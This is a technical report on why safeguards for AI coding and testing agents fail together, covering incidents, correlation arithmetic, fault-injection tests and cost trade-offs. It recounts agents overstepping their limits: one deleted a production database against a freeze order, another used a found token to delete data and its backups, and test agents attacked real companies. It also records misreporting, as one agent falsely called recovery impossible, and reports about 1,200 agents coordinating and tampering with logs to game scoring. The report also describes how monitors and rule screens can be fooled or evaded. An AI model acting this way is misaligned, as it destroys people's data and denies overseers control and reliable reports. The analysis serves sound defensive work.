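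Successful safeguards also leave few reports, since developers have little reason to write about a bad deletion that their harness blocked or a file they restored in ten seconds. Readers therefore can't calculate a screen's miss rate from the reports without knowing how many harmful actions it stopped. The reports also make safeguards appear to fail together more often than they do, because developers usually don't report a failure that another safeguard caught.

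Some reports are impossible to check. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* repeats a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the Reddit post behind the story is no longer online. Other reports appear before the outcome is clear. In the two best-known deletions, the first accounts of what could be recovered were wrong.

### Replit: a rollback that the agent called impossible

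In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit, a service for building software, had deleted his production database. He had told it not to touch anything because of a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. The software engineer Jack Vanlightly recounts that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

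This account rests on Lemkin's own posts. If they are accurate, neither the instruction nor anything else stopped the agent from changing the live database, but recovery worked. It nearly failed because a user who trusted what the agent said would not have tried it. A company should therefore check the system that holds the copies to find out what it can restore, rather than rely on the agent that caused the loss.

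### PocketOS: one request for the database and its backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's production database and all of its volume-level backups (a volume is the unit of storage that holds the database). The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the loss to 24 April 2026.

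In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the incident as described by Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided deleting a volume was a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's machine and sent Railway a deletion request, which Railway's programming interface (API) carried out immediately. On Railway's website, the same deletion would have waited 48 hours, during which the user could have cancelled it.

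Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, but these were instructions to the model. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, he also alleges that Cursor made false claims about guardrails against destructive commands. The agent made the deletion through a web request, so a filter for shell deletion commands would have missed it. A classifier that read the whole request would have been more likely to catch it, because the request contained the word "volumeDelete".

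In a reply quoted by TechRepublic, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But if the guess was the cause, a narrower token would probably have made it harmless. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but the one the agent used gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious.

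Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive restored the data from disaster backups but that a three-month gap remained. Abdelwahab states that the customer has all its data back. Railway's statement is the better evidence because the company carried out the restoration, but it also had an interest in reporting a full recovery. The backups had seemed to be missing only because the deletion removed them from the customer's dashboard.

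The deletion happened on a Friday. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups. The Deep Dive reports that the chief executive stepped in on Sunday evening and restored the data within an hour. Most of the outage therefore came before anyone used an existing copy of the data.

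One token could delete both the live data and the customer's backups, because wiping a Railway volume deletes all of its backups. The token could not delete Railway's own offsite copies, which were the only ones protected from it. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups and recommends exporting separate copies as protection. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

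Those offsite copies did not protect every customer. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing a business's bookings, customer details and financial records to a command inside the database, and asks Railway for the same recovery. According to the accepted reply, Railway keeps those safeguards for lost volumes. This volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command, so the customer needed their own backups and had none on the dashboard. The post does not mention an AI agent, but an agent could issue the same command. A company should list the ways its agent could destroy data and test a restore for each one.

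### Opus 5 and a command that looked like a comparison

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's Reddit post from July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure unsupervised.

The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command that compares versions of a database's structure. The comparison can use a "shadow" database, which the Prisma tool empties before it rebuilds the structure there. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow's. Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from outdated files. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared because the files did not include them.

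The word "diff" suggests a harmless comparison, but the command was dangerous because the address given for the shadow database belonged to the live one. To catch the mistake, a screen would have needed information about where that address led and the fact that Prisma empties the shadow database. A read-only database account would have prevented the loss without either piece of information. Backups and other sources held most of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild part of the site.

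Unlike most agents in the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, this one stopped to check for damage and told the developer immediately. Its honesty limited the delay but could not replace the missing records. The developer had removed two safeguards with one decision, which gave the agent full access to the live database and permission to act without approval.

### A deleted television series and a disputed cause

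In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet published a claim from unnamed sources about the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the claim that the production company had given an AI agent access to a server, and that the agent had deleted the finished season a month before its premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

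The next day, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, in Tom's Hardware, presented the story as another case of an agent deleting something it shouldn't, but also reported TV4's reply that the cause was "the human factor". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement.

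TV4's version is more credible because TV4 investigated the loss and the newspaper's sources are anonymous, though outsiders can't test either account. Nobody disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but the launch has moved to 2027. A company can learn the same lesson about backups whether a person or an agent deleted the files, but a researcher who relied on the first report to count agent accidents would probably have counted one too many.

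### When test agents entered real systems

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. These cases differ from the deletions because the developers had asked the models to carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude's prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests. That left isolation as the main barrier, and Anthropic believes working isolation would have prevented the incidents.

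The models drew different conclusions about where they were:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic reran the episode, it usually continued.
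- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It could reach the company from the exercise network, and the company had the same name as the fictional target.

The third case shows how a failed barrier can also weaken a model's restraint. Opus 4.7 treated access as a sign of permission, so the open connection made the attack seem legitimate as well as possible. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A company that relies on a model's judgement as a backup for its sandbox should therefore test the model with a faulty sandbox.

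A false belief that the internet was simulated does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. In reruns, stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. It now says it should not have based such strong claims on the models' statements, and also attributes their behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness.

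Anthropic tested whether newer safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. The same reasoning had misled the agent, so the agent and the monitors failed for the same reason. Anthropic reports that its new live blocking monitors catch these behaviors reliably, but it tested them on incidents it already knew about.

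Anthropic discovered the incidents too late to limit the harm. It found the first three by reviewing 141,006 test runs and announced them on 30 July. It missed a fourth incident, from January, in that review and found it in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. By the time Anthropic discovered the incidents, Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records from a company's systems. The company might restore the records from backups, but nobody can undo the disclosure of the user data.

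When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Correct isolation would not have prevented every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

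In July, a larger group of agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own sandbox, had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

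The message board let agents share discoveries and coordinate, so the separate sandboxes did not provide 1,200 independent barriers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs to get the scoring system to accept their cheating. Such tampering could also hinder recovery, since investigators need reliable logs to find out what happened. Anthropic, by contrast, found a single agent in each run and no attempt to conceal evidence.

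METR's findings are more independent than Anthropic's assessment of its own models, but the three investigators spent only a combined six days at OpenAI. METR has also agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents.

### Which faults the cases shared

Two of the four deletions were less damaging than first reported because a usable copy survived. In the tests, the harm occurred in other organisations' systems, where the developers had no snapshot to restore.

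| Case | Screening | Confinement | Recovery | Shared fault | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An instruction to change nothing did not stop the agent | The agent could change the live database | A rollback worked | The agent that caused the loss also gave false advice about repairing it | Lemkin's posts |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Written safety rules did not stop the agent | The token gave access to the whole account | The customer's backups seemed lost, but Railway restored the data | One token could delete the database and its backups | Railway's statement and Crane's post |
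| Personal website, July 2026 | The developer let the agent run commands without approval | The agent had full access to the live database | Backups and other sources restored most of the data | One setup decision removed both approval and access limits | One Reddit post |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | The backup failed, but the raw footage survived | None established | TV4's investigation, which found no AI involvement |
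| Anthropic's tests, found in July and August 2026 | Anthropic had switched off its cyber safeguards for the tests | A configuration error left the internet open | Anthropic found the incidents late and could not undo disclosures | The error opened the connection and made the prompt's description of it false | Anthropic's assessment |
| OpenAI's tests, July 2026 | No screen stopped the attack in time | Sandboxed agents could communicate and reach outside systems | The agents had already entered another company's systems and tried to alter logs | A message board connected about 1,200 sandboxes | METR's investigation |

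## Testing whether screening and containment fail independently

One token could delete both the PocketOS database and its backups, so the backups were not the independent safeguard they appeared to be. To find such a link before it causes harm, a company has to measure how often containment fails on the actions that screening misses.

### Calculating joint failure

Suppose screening misses 10% of the harmful actions that the example company's agent proposes, and containment fails on 5% of them. Containment fails if serious harm remains despite the access limits and any recovery, so the company has to decide what counts as serious, such as any leak of customer data. If the failures are independent, the share of harmful actions that defeats both safeguards is:

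*joint failure = 10% × 5% = 0.5%*

Now suppose that a common cause, such as a wrong setting, defeats both safeguards in 2% of cases, while their overall failure rates stay at 10% and 5%. In the remaining 98% of cases, screening then fails 8.2% of the time and containment 3.1%:

*joint failure = 2% + (98% × 8.2% × 3.1%) ≈ 2.2%*

Containment still fails on 5% of all harmful actions, but it now fails on 22% of those that screening misses. Joint failure is therefore more than four times as common as before, even though each safeguard would score the same if tested alone. The 22% matters more, because an action that screening blocks never reaches containment.

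By the same calculation, the company's effort is better spent on the common cause than on other screening misses. Halving the common cause would reduce joint failure from 2.2% to about 1.2%, while halving all the screening misses unrelated to it would reduce joint failure only to 2.1%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that covers any degree of overlap. Write *s* for the failure rate of screening, *c* for that of containment and *ρ* for the correlation between their failures:

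*joint failure = s × c + ρ × √(s(1 − s) × c(1 − c))*

With a correlation of zero, the formula reduces to simple multiplication. In the example with a common cause, the correlation is about 0.27, which is larger than it looks because the highest possible value here is 0.69. At 0.69, every containment failure would coincide with a screening miss.

The two safeguards can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some actions are hard for both to handle. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this idea in 1985, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies it to AI systems that write and check software. Differences in difficulty can also work in the company's favor by making joint failures rarer. Suppose half the harmful actions are deletions and half are leaks, and the safeguards fail independently within each group.

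| | Screening misses | Containment fails, with the same weak spot | Containment fails, with the opposite weak spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 18% | 9% | 1% |
| Leaks | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| Average | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Joint failure | | 0.82% | 0.18% |

The opposite pattern is plausible for coding agents. Anthropic's classifier missed overeager actions, which are often deletions, about three times as often as synthetic attempts to leak data. Recovery can reverse many deletions but no leaks. Screening and containment could therefore prevent more harm together than they would if they failed independently, as long as no common cause makes both fail.

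### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software more reliable by running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. The method works best if separately written programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

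In a million tests, six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent.

Many of the shared failures came from the same mistakes in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Students at both universities made the same errors, and the specification did not cause them. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not apply to other programs and did not make multiple versions useless.

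Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tested 48 programs from five coding products, written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures involved hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed. Safeguards can therefore be worth combining even when their failures are correlated.

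Using different models reduces shared failures more than giving one model different instructions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), found that the choice of model had the strongest effect on whether programs failed together, while prompt wording had almost no effect. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs. Ghanem reports that a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

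Language models used as judges also make similar mistakes to one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. Both studies tested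 models that are now old, and used exam questions rather than tool calls. But the trend suggests that a company can't expect better models to make a panel of judges more independent.

### Yang's test of rules and model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether screens for agent actions fail independently. The test used 1,119 written actions, of which 560 were labeled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow, and 180 as actions that deserve only a warning. One of the five screens was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models.

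| Pair of screens | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 75 and 59 | 7.9 | 7 | 2.06 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 59 and 59 | 6.2 | 29 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10.0 | 49 | 1.21 |

Of the 560 harmful actions, 7 (1.3%) got past both the rules and Claude Opus, close to the rate expected if the two failed independently. Haiku was as accurate as Opus, but 29 actions (5.2%) got past both models. Replacing the rules with Haiku, which was slightly more accurate, would have quadrupled the number of harmful actions that both checks missed.

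Yang's "multiplication-equivalent layers" express this overlap as a single number. The measure asks how many independent screens would let through the same share of harmful actions, if each had the pair's typical miss rate:

*number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the individual miss rates)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the geometric mean of two rates is the square root of their product. Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5%, and raising 10.5% to the power of 1.32 gives 5.2%. The second judge therefore added the equivalent of about a third of an independent layer.

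Two screens that miss exactly the same actions score 1, and two independent screens score 2. When the miss rates differ, the minimum possible score is above 1, so a score means little without that minimum. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of the harmful actions. Paired with a judge, the list scored between 1.91 and 1.97, but the minimum for those pairs was between 1.83 and 1.88.

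A screen's accuracy when tested alone poorly predicted how much it improved the joint result. Yang's extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but did not improve the joint result, because the judges already caught every action that mattered. Using a judge from another company did not help either, because DeepSeek's model overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude models overlapped with each other.

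The results depended on how Yang counted requests for human review. GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if those requests counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. Switching between the two methods reversed five of Yang's conclusions, but under both, pairs of judges overlapped more than pairs that included the rules. A company whose agents work overnight should count a review request as a catch only if the action is blocked until someone answers.

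Above all, no attacker adapted to the screens. An attacker who knew the 174 rules could reword every action so that none of them matched. Only the judge could then catch these actions, so the joint miss rate would rise from 1.3% to the judge's own 10.5%, even if the rewording did not confuse the judge. The near-independence in Yang's data does not protect against someone who looks for actions that both screens miss.

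Alotaibi and Ahmed let attackers adapt in a test of seven safeguards around small chat models. One safeguard, a separate model that checks for harmful content, let through only 3% of one attack but 19% of another, although the second attack used a thirtieth of the effort. They also ran the first attack twice with no safeguards, and it succeeded on largely the same requests each time, with a correlation of 0.62. No two safeguards' failures overlapped measurably more than that. Much of the apparent link between safeguards may therefore come from some requests being easier to exploit than others.

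Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges are independent, even without an attacker. Yang set a limit on how strongly two screens could be linked and still count as independent, but the data were too uncertain to show that any pair met it. The rules also came from the same project as the test actions. They missed 53% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud services, which the rules did not cover. On scripts from another team, every screen missed most cases, and the pairs that included the rules fell about midway between full overlap and independence.

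### What human reviewers added to a classifier

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers allows a comparison of people and a classifier on the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published how many commands each blocked and how many only one blocked. It did not publish how many both missed, but that number can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
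| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

By this calculation, 110 commands (10.4%) would have got past both the testers and the classifier. If the two had failed independently, the figure would have been about 100 (9.5%). If their failures had overlapped completely, it would have been 116 (11.0%), which is every command the classifier missed. The result is therefore closer to complete overlap than to independence, although it is less than one percentage point above the figure for independence.

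The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they were weakest where a second check was most needed. On Yang's scale, the pair would score 1.92 layers, only 0.04 above the minimum of 1.88, so the score is less impressive than it looks.

Adding the testers to the classifier would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110, or by about 5%. Even if the testers' errors had been fully independent of the classifier's, the misses would have fallen only to 100, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands. A reviewer who independently caught half would have left 58. Similarly, in containment, a backup that works only one time in ten can repair only about a tenth of the damage that screening lets through, even if its failures are completely independent.

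### No direct measurement of screening against containment

The studies by Yang and Anthropic compare screens with other screens. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that directly measured how often screening and containment fail on the same actions. Advice on agent security often recommends using both. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), for example, calls for "multiple independent controls", including sandboxes and human review. But controls at different points in a system are not necessarily independent.

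Anthropic's Siren evaluation comes closest to directly measuring whether screening and confinement fail independently, because it shows how screening performs once confinement has failed. It can't show how often the two fail together in ordinary use, because Anthropic created the sandbox flaws itself.

Yang's results give some reason to hope that screening and containment fail independently. The rules and the judges work differently, and their failures overlapped little. A sandbox differs from a judge even more, since it doesn't need to interpret the action's text. But Yang ran every screen separately and correctly, so the experiment didn't include the links between safeguards that a real deployment may have. For example, the same administrator may configure both the classifier and the sandbox, and the same credential may give access to both the data and the backups.

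Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that shared weaknesses matter more than the number of safeguards. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail together, the rate stays at 10%. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for training or designing safe AI against seven conditions that might make them fail. Widely used methods that train a model on human or AI feedback shared most of their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if the model generalised dangerously from its training.

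They conclude that a less reliable technique can deserve priority if it fails under different conditions. For example, suppose a screen misses 10% of harmful actions. If an independent safeguard fails 30% of the time, both will miss only 3% of harmful actions. If a safeguard fails only 5% of the time, but always on actions the screen has missed, both will miss 5%. But the tester study shows that a very weak safeguard adds little, even if it fails under very different conditions.

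Dung and Mai's analysis supports the principle better than it supports any estimate of risk, because it is theoretical and two techniques that share a weakness may still fail on different occasions. It also leaves out monitoring and similar controls, which they consider promising because such controls differ from the techniques in the study. Some of the seven conditions seem relevant to agents. Deception could get a model past a classifier but not past a file permission. But a more capable model might be better both at disguising an action and at finding a gap in the sandbox, and people who find safeguards burdensome might switch off both screening and containment.

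### Faults that can defeat several safeguards

A company can look for common causes of failure by listing what each safeguard depends on, starting with credentials, and marking anything that appears more than once. If the same credential gives access to both the live data and the backups, the company should count confinement and recovery as one safeguard until it protects the backups with a credential the agent can't reach.

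Labels can create the same problem less visibly. Suppose the harness uses a tool's reversibility label to decide both whether to ask for approval and whether to save a copy first. If a tool that deletes records is labeled "read-only", the harness will do neither. If the database instead saved the old value before every change, whatever the label, a wrong label could still cause the harness to skip approval, but the company would have a copy.

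A single model may also judge both an action before it runs and its effects afterwards. If the model approves deleting a folder, it may later accept the missing folder as reasonable. Using another model for the second check may not be enough, since Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges favor answers from models similar to themselves. Giving the second check different evidence can help more, such as the record of a command's effects that Wu, Chen and colleagues gave their model. A fixed check, such as an alarm when more than 100 records disappear, would not depend on a model's judgement.

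*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested whether it helps to give models that approve payments separate evidence. Twelve small models from four families each checked a payment against one of three sources. In the main experiment, the attacks that got fraudulent payments approved could fool models from every family, but only those that read the corrupted source. Zanolini therefore required approvals based on at least two different sources. This rule was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%.

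Using separate sources did not prevent every failure, because the models also read a note from the agent explaining the payment, and an attacker could use that note to make them block correct payments. After one such attack, only models that read a single source still approved, so no rule based on those twelve models could have been both safe and usable. Adding a program that simply compares the payment's fields fixed this for the attacks in the study. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) identifies the underlying weakness, which is that a model monitoring an agent still reads the text of the action it judges, so that text can influence it. The file limits in a sandbox don't have this weakness.

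People can also be a common cause of failure. A developer who approves a cleanup command because it looks routine may accept the deletions for the same reason when reviewing the staged changes. Ghanem points out that reviewers who see a machine's verdict first are no longer independent of it. A second person should therefore review important changes, looking at the list of affected files and recording a decision before reading the agent's explanation.

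A single setting can remove several safeguards. A user who turns off Claude Code's permission checks to avoid prompts might not realise that this can also let blocked commands run outside the sandbox. An administrator can prevent this by enforcing the sandbox limits from a separate system that the user's settings do not affect.

### Testing a deployment with injected faults

In normal operation, an action that screening blocks never runs, so nobody learns whether containment would have held. The company can find out in a disposable copy of its system, with invented customer data and the same settings and backup arrangements as the real one. The copy must have no connection to real services. The test has six steps:

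1. Write harmful actions for each threat, such as mistaken deletions, hidden build scripts and attempts to leak data, along with a harmless version of each. The model that screens the actions should not write them.
2. Let the classifier or reviewer judge every action and record the verdict, but run the action whatever the verdict.
3. Record whether the access limits stopped the action. If they did not, try to repair the damage using only the backups and permissions that would exist in a real incident.
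4. Count how often screening failed, how often containment failed and how often both failed on the same action.
5. Inject one common cause at a time and repeat the test.
6. Turn everything on and let an attacker who knows the design try to defeat the whole system.

The company should record which safeguard stopped each action, because a good outcome doesn't show that every safeguard worked. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested a defense meant to keep agents from recalling malicious instructions stored in their memory. With one model, the defense failed to block the instructions in all 37 runs that contained them. Twenty-four of those runs ended without a leak because the model refused to carry out the instructions, but anyone looking only at outcomes would have credited the defense.

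Suppose the company tests 400 harmful actions. Screening misses 40, containment fails on 20, and both fail on nine. If the failures were independent, we would expect only two joint failures, so nine is 4.5 times the expected number. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio, where 1 means independence and a higher value means the safeguards tend to fail together. Containment failed on nine of the 40 actions that screening missed (22.5%) but on only 11 of the 360 it caught (3%). The company should examine those nine for a common cause. It should also calculate the ratio for each threat, since an average could hide a high rate of joint failure for one threat.

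A few hundred tests can reveal a strong link between screening failures and containment failures, but can't rule out a weak one. If the company found no joint failures in 400 tests, the true joint failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.75%, which in this example is higher than the rate expected if the two failed independently. The company can save effort by screening thousands of actions without running them, then testing containment on every action that screening misses and on a random sample of the rest.

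Random tests on a correctly configured copy will not show what happens when the configuration is wrong, so the company has to introduce configuration errors deliberately.

| Injected fault | What to check |
|---|---|
| Leave a copy of the database credential where the agent can find it | Can the agent delete the test backups as well as the test data? |
| Label a deleting tool as read-only | Does the system still save a copy before the deletion? |
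| Make the classifier approve everything | Do the access limits hold, and can the company restore what they do not protect? |
| Prevent the sandbox from starting | Does the harness stop, or does it run commands without a sandbox? |
| Have the agent describe serious damage as a successful cleanup | Does the later check still raise an alarm? |
| Ask the person who approved a harmful command to review its results | Does that person notice the damage, and does a second reviewer? |

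Injecting a fault shows its effects but not how often it will occur. The company can estimate the frequency from its own records, for instance by counting misconfigured machines. If two in every 100 machines run agents without screening, a sandbox or backups, and agents propose harmful actions equally often on every machine, those machines are the 2% common cause in the calculation above. Correcting them would then prevent more harm than improving the classifier.

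The final attack has to target the complete system, because results for separate safeguards do not combine reliably. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that separate tests can make a system look weaker than it is, since two safeguards can each fail against an attack designed for that safeguard even when no single attack defeats both. Their own results show that separate tests can also make a system look better than it is. The combined safeguards had a measured false-alarm rate of 83%, compared with the 60% estimated from separate tests. The estimates of attack success were also too low wherever the data allowed a clear comparison.

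The company should repeat the test whenever it changes a model, a credential or a sandbox setting. Ghanem recommends keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly. The model can also change without notice. In 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Claude Opus 5, an older version answered instead, and in 36 of those the only sign was the model name recorded with each reply. The company should therefore log which model made each decision, both during the test and in daily use.

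## Dividing effort between the two strategies

After testing its safeguards, the example company knows roughly how often each one fails and has to decide which to improve first. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways of spending money on a risk. "Self-protection" makes a loss less likely, as a lock does for burglary, while "self-insurance" makes a loss smaller, as a sprinkler does for fire. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies this distinction to how countries protect themselves.

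Screening is self-protection and recovery is self-insurance. Confinement can be either, because a read-only account prevents deletions, while a smaller shared folder limits how much an agent can delete.

### Why each safeguard lowers the value of the other

By the expected-loss formula, the saving from better screening is:

*loss avoided = number of harmful actions × reduction in the miss rate × average harm left after containment*

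Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions a year, screening misses 10% of them, and each miss costs $10,000. The expected annual loss is $100,000, and halving the miss rate saves $50,000. If good backups have already cut the average cost of a miss to $2,000, halving the miss rate saves only $10,000. Likewise, backups are worth less to a company whose screening already catches nearly everything.

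Expected loss is the chance of a bad action multiplied by the damage it would do, but this alone doesn't determine whether a company should spread its money across prevention and containment or concentrate it on one. If every $10,000 spent on prevention halved the chance, and every $10,000 spent on containment halved the damage, $40,000 would cut the expected loss to a sixteenth however the company divided it. The usual reason to spread spending is that the cheap improvements run out. A first separate backup may prevent most of the damage from deletions, while a third adds little. The company should therefore compare how much the next $10,000 would reduce the expected loss if spent on each.

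### A worked allocation

All the figures in this example are invented. The company expects its agent to propose three kinds of harmful action in a year.

| Harmful action | Number proposed | Miss rate | Harm per miss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting customer records | 40 | 20% | $20,000 | $160,000 |
| Leaking data to an outside site | 10 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Sending a wrong message or release through an approved channel | 20 | 20% | $10,000 | $40,000 |

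The total is $300,000. The company can make any of three improvements. Separate backups would cut the harm from each deletion by 90%. A better classifier would halve every miss rate. Tighter network limits would stop 80% of the leaks that get past the classifier. The main drawback of the classifier and the network limits is that they block or delay work, and the main drawback of the backups is the staff time needed to test them.

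| Improvement, bought alone | Loss avoided | Work lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate backups | $144,000 | $15,000 | $129,000 |
| Better classifier | $150,000 | $40,000 | $110,000 |
| Tighter network limits | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |

The classifier avoids the most loss on its own, but the company should buy the backups first because they interfere less with work. With the backups, the company's expected loss is $156,000. Adding the classifier would avoid only $78,000 of that, but would still leave the company $40,000 better off after costs. Also adding the network limits would avoid another $40,000 but cost $60,000, so the company should buy only the backups and the classifier, even though each of the three would be worth buying on its own.

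### When the ranking changes

The ranking depends on assumptions that a real company could easily get wrong. Each row below changes one assumption and gives the new net gain from each improvement, again bought alone.

| Changed assumption | Backups | Classifier | Network limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $129,000 | $110,000 | $20,000 |
| Each leak costs $250,000 | $129,000 | $185,000 | $140,000 |
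| Each leak costs $1 million | $129,000 | $560,000 | $740,000 |
| Half of all restores fail | $57,000 | $110,000 | $20,000 |
| The classifier's extra catches account for only a fifth of the loss | $129,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Network limits cost only $5,000 in lost work | $129,000 | $110,000 | $75,000 |

Which protection to fund first depends most on the cost of a leak. Backups come first if a leak would cost less than $138,000, the classifier comes first between $138,000 and $400,000, and network limits come first above $400,000. A company that holds medical records should therefore spend differently from one that holds published price lists, even if both run the same agent.

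The table has a row for the classifier's extra catches because those catches, like the actions that pass a screen, are not a random sample. A vendor could truthfully report that its new classifier halves the miss rate even if the extra catches are mostly mistakes that do little harm. The company should therefore weight each test case by the harm it would cause.

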